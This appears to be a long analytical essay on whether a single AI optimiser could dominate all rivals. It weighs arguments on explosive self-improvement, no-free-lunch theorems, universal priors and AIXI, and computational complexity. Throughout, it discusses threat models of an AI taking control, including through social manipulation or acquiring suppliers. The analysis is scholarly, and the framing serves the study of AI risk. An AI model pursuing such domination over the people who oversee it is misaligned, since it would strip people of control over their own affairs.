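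The third group rests on a misreading of history. Bostrom gets explosive growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by supposing that systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, as if Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, had needed no extra work. But Thorstad says the research effort needed to keep chips improving at that pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

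These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that explosive growth is the default, but they do less to weaken the claim that one competitor could get far enough ahead to win. Thorstad mostly argues against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. A machine held to a tenfold gain by a bottleneck would still be ten times faster than a rival that hadn't made the same improvement. He recognises that slower growth wouldn't make AI safe, but argues that people who expect an AI to take control would have to work harder to explain how. Slower growth would also give rivals more time to compete and humanity more time to react.

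His fifth reason also depends on how performance is measured. In chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score a hundred times as much. If a player's rating rises linearly, the expected score ratio against a fixed opponent therefore rises exponentially.

A machine able to copy itself might complicate the fishing comparison by expanding its research effort, much as firms kept transistor counts doubling by employing more and more researchers. Thorstad anticipates this objection and replies that the ideas run out whoever is looking for them. But whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on whether the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the effort available to find them (see "How much extra search and self-improvement buy"). If difficulty rises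 faster, followers benefit because they can copy discoveries that took the leader a lot of effort to make.

### Forecasting, persuasion and people with AI

A machine might improve enormously and still do some tasks only slightly better than people. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view that it is a separate species. According to a summary of the paper, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of humans and AI in areas such as forecasting and persuasion.

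The first of the argument's two premises is that some tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning mistakes that even the best possible method would make because the outcome is partly random. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best strategy is to predict heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. If a trained forecaster is already right 68% of the time, a superintelligence can improve on that by at most two percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit in predicting events such as elections. They are also sceptical that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

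The second premise is that the machine's rivals will have AI too. According to the same summary, humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors because they have better tools and more knowledge. An AI acting alone should therefore be compared with people using AI, not with people working without it.

If both premises hold, they weaken premise 1 of the opposing case, because a machine couldn't be far better than people at everything that matters. They also weaken premise 4, because the people it faced wouldn't be defenceless. Forecasting and persuasion are important examples because Bostrom's AI would need them for strategising and social manipulation.

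Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the effects of AI to take decades. Factories took about forty years to become more productive with electricity, because owners had to redesign them around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on the paper, Narayanan stresses the large gap between AI models and useful products. Slow adoption would give rivals time to respond, but the evidence is about existing organisations and may not apply to an AI that could set up new ones.

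The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that evidence has already falsified the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will (see "What contests between unequal players have shown"). It also suggests that the argument may become outdated, as similar arguments about chess did. A person who overrules a modern chess engine usually makes the move worse, so adding a human to the team no longer helps. The same could happen in forecasting even if irreducible error kept the machine's advantage small.

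A small advantage can also add up, as it does over the moves of a chess game. A gambler who wins 52% of even-money one-dollar bets can expect to make $40 from 1,000 bets, which bad luck could easily wipe out. Over 10,000 bets the expected profit is $400, and a loss is very unlikely. Irreducible error limits how much better one forecast can be, but the better forecaster can still use that advantage repeatedly.

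Randomness also matters much less in some of the other skills Bostrom lists. A security flaw is either in a program or not, and a better chip design works every time. An AI might compete through hacking and technology rather than elections. How well AI tools protect people also depends on which ones they can use. If the strongest AI is the opponent, people can use only weaker ones, and they need to be sure that those are on their side.

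### What would have to be true for all four to fail

For one optimiser to dominate despite these arguments, several conditions would have to hold together:

- Against Hanson, one project would have to make improvements that others couldn't copy, buy or rediscover in time.
- Against Benthall, rewriting a program would have to get much more out of existing computers and data, or the machine would have to acquire more of both without rising costs slowing it down.
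- Against Thorstad, the gains would have to outpace the growing difficulty of research for long enough to put the leader beyond its rivals' reach. They wouldn't have to continue forever.
- Against Narayanan and Kapoor, the skills that decide the contest would have to leave a lot of room above people using the best AI available to them, or small advantages would have to accumulate before those people could respond.

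Some of these conditions would probably hold or fail together. A method that learned far more from the same data would answer Benthall's objection and could also produce much of the growth that Thorstad doubts. Hanson's argument could survive even then, because other developers might copy the method. The leader's advantage would depend on how long copying took. If AI systems doubled in ability every month, a leader two months ahead of its rivals would be four times as capable as them, and a leader one year ahead would be 4,096 (2^12) times as capable.

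## Whether any optimiser can be better in general

Premise 1 of the case for domination holds that one optimiser can be better than another across a wide range of real-world problems. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to contradict this. They proved that all search methods perform equally well on average when every possible objective function is weighted equally. People often cite the theorem as proof that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle nearly any intellectual task, can't exist. If they were right, a generally superior optimiser would be impossible too, and premise 1 would fail.

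### The theorem and a proof by counting

Let X be the search space and Y the set of possible scores, both finite. An objective function f gives each point in X one score from Y. If |X| is the number of points and |Y| the number of scores, there are |Y|^|X| possible functions. A search method picks a point, sees its score, uses that to pick the next point, and never returns to a point it has already tried. After m queries it has seen a sequence of m scores, d. The theorem is that for any two methods a and b, and any sequence d:

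Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a gets the scores d in its first m queries on function f, and Σ_f is the sum over every possible function. Wolpert and Macready write in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that "any two algorithms are equivalent when their performance is averaged across all possible problems".

Their original proof used induction, according to *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012), but counting is enough. If a method makes no random choices, its first query is always the same point. The score there determines the second query, the first two scores determine the third, and so on. A sequence of m scores therefore fixes which m points the method visits, and the method gets that sequence on exactly those functions that give those points those scores. The other |X| − m points can have any scores, so there are |Y|^(|X| − m) such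 functions, whichever method is used. A method that makes random choices is an average of methods that don't, so the result covers it too.

It follows that any measure calculated from the scores seen, such as the best score so far, has the same average for every method.

A small example has three points in a row, each with a score of 0 or 1. There are eight possible functions: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. A searcher has two queries and wants to find a 1. If she tries the left point and then the middle one, she fails only on 000 and 001. If she tries the middle and then the right, she fails only on 000 and 100. Every method that queries two different points fails on exactly 2^(3 − 2) = 2 functions, so if all eight are equally likely, it finds a 1 with probability 3/4.

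Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) point out in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that, under this result, a method that moves towards higher scores takes as long on average to find the highest one as a method that moves towards lower scores.

The same counting works for prediction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. It is observed to turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. There are 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, that fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. If all functions are equally likely, the observations give no reason to prefer 0 as the answer, though most people would guess it.

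Ebtekar and colleagues show that if all sequences of problems are equally likely, solving any number of them reveals nothing about the next. A learner that does better than chance must start with some bias that it didn't get from its data.

### Structure makes some methods better

If the searcher knows that scores never decrease from left to right, only four of the eight functions remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. If these are equally likely, the first query finds a 1 in three of the four cases when it is made at the rightmost point, two at the middle point and one at the leftmost.

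Even a little structure in a problem can greatly reduce the number of queries a search needs. If 1,048,576 points in a row each score 0 or 1, and the scores never decrease from left to right, a searcher that always queries the middle of the remaining range can find where the 0s turn into 1s in at most 21 queries. Checking the points one by one from the left would take about half a million on average.

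Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that when all the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods perform equally if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed if rearranging any member's scores among the points, such as turning 001 into 010, always gives a function that is also in the set. The set 001, 010 and 100 is closed, and any first query has a one in three chance of finding the 1. The non-decreasing set isn't closed, because it contains 001 but not 010.

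Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended the condition to functions that aren't all equally likely. All methods perform equally if and only if any two functions with the same scores in a different order have the same probability. In the three-point example, 001, 010 and 100 must share one probability, and 011, 101 and 110 must share another. The functions 000 and 111 can each have any probability, since reordering their scores doesn't change them.

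Few sets of problems meet this condition. The eight functions form 255 non-empty sets, of which only 15 are closed. With ten points instead of three, there are 2^1,024 − 1 non-empty sets, of which only 2,047 are closed. These counts prove little on their own, because the sets of problems people meet in practice aren't chosen at random. But Igel and Toussaint also argue, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, that those sets are unlikely to be closed. For example, swapping two neighbouring stops on a delivery round usually changes its length only slightly. If someone shuffled the lengths among the routes, knowing one good route would no longer help in finding others.

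The suitcase problem from the opening section shows how unusual real objective functions are. A table giving each of the 1,048,576 packings an arbitrary score of 0 or 1 would take 1,048,576 bits to write down. The traveller's rule takes only 41 numbers: twenty for usefulness, twenty for weight and one for the airline's limit. Nearly all the functions in the theorem's average have no such short rule.

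*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem also fails for methods that revisit points, and *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorem holds for functions on the real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. Toussaint (2024), in a university lecture titled *No Free Lunch*, considers continuity less important. He thinks the main point still holds, because no method can search intelligently if the score at one place gives no information about the score anywhere else. He calls the theorem "almost trivial" and says that the difficult part is interpreting it.

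### Equal queries and unequal resources

The theorem compares methods after the same number of distinct queries. Wolpert and Macready say they aren't concerned with running time or memory. Real competitors differ greatly in both, and these differences matter even when the problem has no structure.

Suppose each packing of the suitcase has a different score, assigned at random. The best of any 1,024 packings will rank about 1,023rd on average, which is roughly 10 bits of optimisation power. Each doubling of the number of packings tried adds about one bit, whatever order the searcher tries them in. If a leader tries 1,000 packings and a rival tries one other packing, the leader finds the better one 1,000 times out of 1,001.

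A fast optimiser can be better in general than a slow one, even if no method is cleverer than any other. But a large advantage would take many queries, since each extra bit doubles the total needed. Any large advantage that doesn't come from brute force has to come from exploiting structure in the problem.

### Why contests are different

The original theorem covers one optimiser facing a fixed objective function. In a contest, a strategy's payoff also depends on the opponent's reply. Wolpert and Macready found that some methods of preparing for a contest beat others on average over all possible problems.

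They studied self-play, in which a program plays practice games and then chooses a strategy, the "champion", for a later match. They assume that the opponent in this match will find the most damaging reply. If f(x, r) is the payoff when the champion uses strategy x and the opponent replies with r, the champion's score is:

g(x) = the smallest value of f(x, r) over all replies r

In their smallest example, the champion has two strategies, the opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is either 1/2 or 1. That makes sixteen possible payoff functions. Suppose there is time for two practice games. A thorough player could try both replies against strategy 1, choose it if both payoffs are 1, and otherwise switch to strategy 2. A broad player could try one reply against each strategy and choose whichever did better. Counting through the sixteen functions gives these results:

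| Preparation | Functions on which the champion is sure of a payoff of 1 |
|---|---|
| Both replies to one strategy | 7 of 16 |
| One reply to each strategy | 6 of 16 |
| No practice games | 4 of 16 |

The thorough player does better because the result depends on payoffs a player may not have seen in practice. In ordinary search, a method's performance depends only on the scores found during the search. Here, a strategy that did well against one reply can still fail against the other, so a player knows what a strategy guarantees only after trying every reply to it.

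The gap remains in larger games. With ten strategies, ten replies to each, ten practice games and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* give an average guaranteed payoff of 0.123 for the thorough method, 0.100 for the broad one and 0.091 without practice. The paper concludes that the better method is superior on every payoff function, but its calculations show only an average advantage, and the broad method does better on some functions.

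This result means the theorem doesn't rule out one player being better than another in contests, but it doesn't show that the better player wins. Even the strategy with the best guaranteed outcome may guarantee very little. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who knows the next throw can always beat it. The result also depends on choosing a champion for a later match. Wolpert and Macready find that the no-free-lunch theorem still applies when there is no champion, as in the ordinary evolution of competing species. Opponents with limited memory raise a separate question (see "How much stronger a player must be to beat every weaker one").

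### Methods that work on every well-defined problem

The searcher in the theorem can only obtain scores for the candidates it tries. People and programs can usually also read a description of the problem, which makes a very different kind of general method possible.

Some problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check, such as finding two numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number. For these, the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a method that needs no insight into the problem. It runs every possible program in parallel, gives shorter programs more of the time, and checks each output until one is correct. A program k bits long gets roughly 2^−k of the time, so if it solves the problem in time t, Levin's search takes at most about 2^k × t. The search is therefore slower than the best specialised program by at most a constant factor, however large the problem.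 For a 100-bit program, that factor is about 10^30.

Hutter found a way to remove the huge factor. His method, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts with any program known to solve the problem correctly, even a very slow one. It then works through all the proofs in a formal system, looking for a proof that some other program p always gives the same answers within a stated time, t_p(x), on input x. It runs the program with the best proven time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the total time as proportional to:

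5 × t_p(x) + d × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c

The constants d and c depend on the program p but not on the input x. When the time bound is quick to calculate and the input is large enough, Hutter's method is therefore only about five times slower than the fastest program whose speed anyone can prove.

The constant c is the same for every input, but it hides most of the work, because the method has to find the proof first. If the shortest proof is 1,000 bits long, there are about 10^301 strings of that length to go through, which is more than any computer could ever check.

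These methods show that it is logically possible for one program to be good at every well-defined problem, but not that it would beat its rivals. A specialised program that exists today will finish long before Hutter's method has found its proof. The method is also public, so rivals could run it too, and it gives nobody a lead. And it only matches the fastest provable program, so problems that no fast program can solve will still take a long time (see "Whether hard combinatorial problems limit the advantage").

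### Giving simple problems more weight

If treating all functions as equally likely is unrealistic, some other weighting might be better. Everitt and colleagues assume that an unknown computer program generated the objective function, and they give simpler functions more weight:

weight of f = constant × 2^−K(f)

K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces f, given the search space and the possible scores. A function whose shortest program has 20 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program has 30 bits. If a computer runs random coin flips as a program, the probability that it produces a given function matches that function's weight up to a constant factor. Ray Solomonoff proposed this idea in the 1960s as a general theory of prediction. It is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations.

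With this weighting, some methods do better than others on average, so there is a free lunch, but it is small. Everitt and colleagues prove, under weak assumptions, that no computable method can perform much better than random search.

Needle-in-a-haystack functions, which score 1 at one of the million packings and 0 at all the others, suggest why. A program for such a function needs only a short instruction and 20 bits to locate the 1. Each function has a small weight, but there are a million of them, so together they keep a substantial share of the total. No optimiser can search for the 1 better than by trying one packing after another, and these very long searches dominate the average.

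The measure is also harsh because it counts the queries needed to find the very best point. It ignores how quickly a method reaches the top thousandth of the range, although that could easily be enough to beat a rival. The result shows that simplicity alone guarantees little, but the problems people face have much more structure than that, so it doesn't rule out large gains on them.

### The choice of language

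Another difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in formal terms, on the universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A function that takes one short instruction in one language may take pages in another.

This makes little difference to prediction in the long run. A program can translate one language into another, so changing the machine changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the same isn't true of action. The paper studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had proposed as a model of perfect intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simple ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

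Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that makes AIXI obey any fixed rule of behaviour. Under this machine, it is a simple hypothesis that the world looks normal while the agent obeys the rule but never gives any reward again after it disobeys. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI assigns this hypothesis a probability of 10/11. Its expected reward from disobeying is then at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so it will obey if it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. It will also never find out that the hypothesis is false, because while it obeys, it observes the same things it would if the hypothesis were true.

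This matters for defining general superiority, because Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, quoted in the opening section, gives a number only once someone decides how much weight each environment gets. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI scores close to the minimum with one choice of the reference machine that sets these weights, and that any computable rule of behaviour can score close to the maximum with a suitable choice. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

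The machines in these proofs are contrived, and one is described as unnatural even in the paper that uses it. An agent that sometimes explored at random could also escape some of the traps. But nobody has found a principle for choosing the right machine, so a universal ranking of optimisers still depends on human judgement about which worlds are plausible.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up on an absolute measure of simplicity. Their ideal predictor gives more weight to short programs that can access all the information its user already has, including existing software and data. They prove that, apart from a constant, a competing predictor can do better only to the extent that the competitor's code contains extra information about what will happen.

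Their theorem limits what an optimiser can achieve by reasoning alone. If a rival chooses a 128-bit password at random, the ideal predictor without the password can guess it with a probability of at most 2^−128, however long it runs. The rival, who knows the password, can predict it perfectly. The ideal predictor can't be computed, so real systems can only approximate it. Like Benthall's argument about data, this suggests that a leader would need access to the world, not just a better program.

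### The dispute over general intelligence

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it doesn't. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, where people lack the memory to search many lines of play and machines easily beat them.

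Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

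Neither argument settles whether a machine could outdo everyone. Being able to learn everything eventually isn't the same as being better at it. An old desktop computer with enough added memory could, in theory, compute anything a modern supercomputer can, but it would be slower. LeCun's argument, if anything, supports premise 1. If human abilities are narrow and people are bad at chess without noticing it, there may be many other tasks on which a machine could overtake them.

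In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) reject AGI as a goal and propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and could also do things they can't. It would be superior to people in every area that mattered, even if no one called it general.

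In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses no-free-lunch results to argue that calling a system general is meaningless without saying which tasks count and how often each comes up. He proves that if a system fails at even one task, a different mix of tasks can make it fail the test. Suppose it solves 999 tasks out of 1,000 and the test allows a failure rate of 5%. It passes if all the tasks are equally common, but fails if the task it can't do comes up a tenth of the time.

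Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks are enough, but his proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. A system that fails much less often than permitted would still meet the standard after a small change. His argument also concerns absolute standards, whereas domination is a comparison. A machine that does better than a person on every task in some collection has the higher average whatever the mix. The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out only when the collection also includes all the patternless problems.

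*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) examines restricted classes of functions that take only two values and finds groups of methods that differ in efficiency. It suggests that the no free lunch theorem can be a poor guide on real, finite computers, because performance may depend on the structure of a restricted class of problems.

### What the theorem shows about superintelligence

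The theorem rules out a method that does better than every other across all conceivable problems, but a superintelligence wouldn't need to be such a method. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that prints brilliant scientific papers every few minutes in every field. The explainer notes that this AI would be compatible with the theorem even if the minds inside it could think a thousand times faster and copy themselves at will. Such a machine would have to do worse than others on some problems, but these could be patternless ones that never come up.

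An optimiser can be better in general only if it makes some assumptions about the world. Toussaint says that there can be no AGI if "general" means making no assumptions, and then lists some that people readily accept: objects interact mainly with what is near them, the laws of physics are the same in different places, and neighbouring parts of an image tend to look alike. People rely on these regularities too, so relying on them would not make a machine less general than its human rivals.

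A more serious worry is that a generalist might lose to specialists. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, another LessWrong post, concedes that the resources behind a general system could probably produce a better specialised system for any single task. For instance, a chess program can store a table of good opening moves, but no system has room for such a table for every possible game. If a generalist split its resources equally among ten fields, it might face a specialist in each one with ten times the resources for that field.

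The post answers that a general system with more resources could include the specialists. It might also learn things in one field that help in others, or build a specialised program when it needs one. The generalist's handicap would then depend on its budget, how much knowledge carries over between fields, and how much each field can still be improved, none of which the theorem specifies.

The first half of premise 1, that one optimiser can be better than another across real-world problems, therefore holds. The second half, that a machine could be far better than any person or organisation, needs evidence about the actual problems and rivals.

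Rivals can also create small patternless problems on purpose. The mathematician's neighbour rolled a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors, which left her nothing to predict. A lock with a random 128-bit key is another such problem if it reveals only whether a guess is right. Every order of guessing is then equally good, and finding the key takes about 1.7 × 10^38 guesses on average, or about five trillion years for a machine that makes a billion billion guesses a second.

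But few defences are as featureless as that lock. Someone has to store the key, and a thief may steal it or trick its owner into revealing it. Most encryption systems also have a mathematical structure that an attacker can study, so their safety depends on how hard that structure is to exploit.

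## Whether hard combinatorial problems limit the advantage

Premise 2 of the case for domination is that computational hardness doesn't cap a superior optimiser's advantage. Many practical problems, such as routing lorries and laying out circuits, involve choosing the best of an enormous number of combinations, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best one. If even a superintelligence couldn't solve such problems, it might do little better on them than its rivals.

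### The travelling salesman problem

A salesman has to visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. For ten cities there are 181,440 tours, which a laptop can check in a moment. For twenty cities there are about 6 × 10^16, which would take a machine checking a billion tours a second about two years. For thirty cities the same machine would need about 140 trillion years.

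Cleverer methods don't check most of the tours. But the worst-case running time of every known method that guarantees the shortest tour grows exponentially with the number of cities, n. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows only polynomially, as n² or n³ does. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30.

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check evidence for a "yes". For example, "Is there a tour shorter than 1,000 km?" belongs to NP, because anyone who has such a tour can prove that the answer is "yes" by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient methods can solve, so an efficient method for the travelling salesman problem would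 prove that P = NP. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but nearly all complexity theorists believe they do.

### What a million times more computing buys

The arithmetic is easier for satisfiability, another NP-hard problem. The aim is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try.

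Suppose a computer has time to check 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15, which is every combination of 50 binary variables. In the same time, a computer a million times faster can handle only 70 variables, because a million is about 2^20. Adding 20 more would take another millionfold increase in speed.

The best known methods for problems with three variables per clause take roughly 1.3^n steps in the worst case. With one of these, the original computer could handle about 132 variables and the faster one about 185, so the extra speed adds about 53 variables. An optimiser that discovered such a method while its rivals were still trying every combination would gain more from it than from a million times more computing. But the time would still grow exponentially, so the optimiser would soon reach problems it couldn't solve.

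### Limits on approximate answers

People who can't find the best answer usually settle for a good one, but there are theorems about how good an answer an efficient method can guarantee. The clause "A or B or not C" fails only if all three of its parts are false. If someone tosses a coin to set each variable, this happens with probability 1/8. For formulas with three distinct variables in every clause, coin tosses therefore satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average.

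In 1997 the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method is guaranteed to satisfy any fixed share of the clauses above 7/8, even when some choice of values satisfies them all.

With a million clauses, coin tosses satisfy 875,000 on average and a perfect solver satisfies at most 1,000,000, which is 14.3% more. However, the number of satisfied clauses may be a poor measure of success. If the clauses are the design rules for a computer chip, a design that breaks 125,000 of them is useless, and only a design that satisfies them all can be sold.

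These limits differ greatly from problem to problem. Packing a suitcase as usefully as possible is also NP-hard when the number of items can grow, but efficient methods can get within 1%, or any other chosen percentage, of the best packing's usefulness. Finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other is much harder to approximate. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a group even a thousandth as large as the largest.

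### Complexity as an argument against runaway AI

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. One is that even exponential improvements cannot overcome computational complexity. For example, if computing power doubles every two years and a problem takes 2^n steps, the largest problem a machine can solve in a given time grows by one variable every two years. If a program solves the travelling salesman problem by trying every tour, going from 20 cities to 21 multiplies the work by 20, which takes more than four doublings of computing power to offset.

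Walsh recognises that most complexity results concern the worst case and that AI often relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. But he points out that heuristics have limits too, so there will be problems for which even a superhuman intelligence can't find a good approximate solution. In 2016 he still expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, but without runaway growth.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a machine doesn't have to solve impossible problems to count as superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He also suggests switching to other kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, but that probably wouldn't remove the obstacle. The best general quantum search method takes about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n, so a machine could handle twice as many variables in the same number of steps,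 but the growth would still be exponential.

Yampolskiy had gone further than Walsh in an earlier paper, which he quotes in his reply. He wrote that for some classes of problem, any better solutions would come from more hardware and "not higher intelligence". The improvement from 2^n to 1.3^n is a counterexample, because it came from better ideas.

The novelist Ramez Naam made a similar case in two blog posts in early 2014, which Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity* reports that he believes smarter-than-human machines are possible but "tremendously harder" to build than enthusiasts think. His main example is computational chemistry, which began in the 1950s. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did then, but the field's problems are still hard because the computation they require grows much faster than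 the number of particles.

Naam applied the same reasoning to the design of minds. He wrote that if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This is a mistake, because the AI could copy itself. Under his assumption, the correct figure is about 141%. If a team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2, that AI can apply twice the effort, so its successor would have an intelligence of 2 × √2, or about 2.83.

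The slip doesn't ruin his argument, because if every generation has the same time and hardware, the next one reaches 3.36 and the series approaches 4 without passing it. Gwern objects that the hardware needn't stay the same, since an AI could acquire more computers for each further step. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the dispute to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Much depends on how quickly the returns to further effort fall (see "How much extra search and self-improvement buy").

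Some commenters on LessWrong have argued that NP-hardness would slow self-improvement directly. Designing a circuit involves versions of the travelling salesman problem. Managing a computer's memory involves graph colouring, which here means assigning data to storage slots so that no two items needed at the same time share one. Both problems are NP-hard, so an AI trying to improve its own hardware and software might soon run into diminishing returns.

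Engineers already face both problems, though, and have greatly improved chips and software without solving either exactly. The commenter who raised the argument also conceded that cases that come up in practice may be much easier than the worst ones.

### Protein folding

Naam also mentioned protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Even a short chain has too many possible shapes to try one by one. In standard simplified models, where the protein settles into the shape with the least energy, finding that shape is NP-hard.

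In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international test with close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. It learned from shapes biologists had already measured and from comparisons between related proteins. It didn't solve the NP-hard problem, which covers every possible chain of amino acids. Living things use only a tiny share of them, and natural selection has favoured those that fold reliably.

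According to *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, evolution's success shows only that the surviving sequences fold easily. Someone designing entirely new molecules couldn't assume that an arbitrary sequence would be as predictable. But a designer can choose sequences that fold easily, as natural selection did. The NP-hardness of protein folding had seemed to rule out fast progress in the whole field, yet it left a lot of room for a better predictor. DeepMind then published its program and the predicted shapes of over 200 million proteins, so its rivals also benefited.

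### Gwern's replies

Gwern sets out the argument from complexity in full so that each step is open to attack:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.

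The argument's conclusion is that even the most intelligent AI would make little difference. Gwern considers every premise questionable or false, and thinks the argument fails if even one is false.

He begins his reply to the first premise by distinguishing the worst case from the typical one. He quotes a researcher whose planning program solved a satisfiability problem with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses without backtracking. A method that took 1.3^n steps for n variables could not feasibly finish even with 1,000 variables. The problem came from a satellite planning task, so it had structure that the program could exploit. Random problems of that size can be much harder.

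An optimiser can also settle for an approximate answer or change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can still do its job if somebody puts barcodes on the floor. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann that people would learn to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. An AI that couldn't forecast how a market would respond to a new product might be able to buy the main suppliers instead. Changing the problem in this way takes resources, so this argument is strongest for an optimiser that already has some power.

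Gwern disputes the third premise because complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two programs may both take time proportional to n², but one may do each step a thousand times faster because of better code or special chips. He quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says that P ≠ NP would limit brains as well as computers and implies nothing about the differences between them. Aaronson adds that robots would need only better heuristics than ours to defeat humanity.

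How much a constant-factor speedup helps depends on how fast the work grows with the problem's size, n. In the same time, an optimiser that is a thousand times faster can solve a problem about 32 times as large if the work grows as n², and 10 times as large if it grows as n³. If the work grows as 2^n, it can add only ten variables. Gwern's reply is therefore convincing for problems with moderate growth, but it does little to weaken the third premise for exponential ones, unless the optimiser also finds a better method.

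Gwern answers the fourth premise by arguing that small leads can bring large rewards, especially in competition. He compares the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, with that of Komodo, a leading engine in 2016. The ratings imply that Komodo would score about 94% against Carlsen in a single game. If games could not be drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. On the fifth premise, he notes that advantages can compound over time (see "When an advantage grows into control").

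He also uses Go to answer Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who had argued that some mathematical problems are so complicated that people who work on them will always have jobs. Myhrvold contrasted these problems with chess and Go, where machines have done well. But Go is also very hard in the formal sense. Deciding who should win from a given position is probably harder than the problems in NP, yet machines beat every human player.

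### What complexity theory still tells us

A complexity theorist who debated the essay with Gwern online accepted that worst-case results often don't apply in practice, but thought Gwern had gone too far. The theorist argued that many problems are hard in practice, such as scheduling an airline's flights, finding mathematical proofs, and checking that a program has no bugs, and that theory explains why. A superintelligence would do better than people at all three, the theorist thought, but would not be omnipotent. It might never be able to predict accurately how the world would respond to its political moves.

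The theorist suspected that a quantum computer the size of the galaxy couldn't work out the correct result from a randomly chosen Go position, but an AI doesn't need that result to beat human players decisively. Gwern answered that this doesn't fully refute Naam, who could still say that everyone faces the same limits and is therefore about equally powerful. In Go, the results of games refute the claim of roughly equal power. For other problems, somebody has to measure how far people are from the limit.

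Others corrected Gwern's technical examples. He lists randomised methods among the ways round a hard problem, but most theorists suspect that any yes-or-no problem a randomised method can solve efficiently can also be solved efficiently without randomness. He also mentions quantum computers while discussing constant factors, but their steps are much slower than an ordinary computer's, and any advantage comes from needing a number of steps that grows more slowly with the size of the problem.

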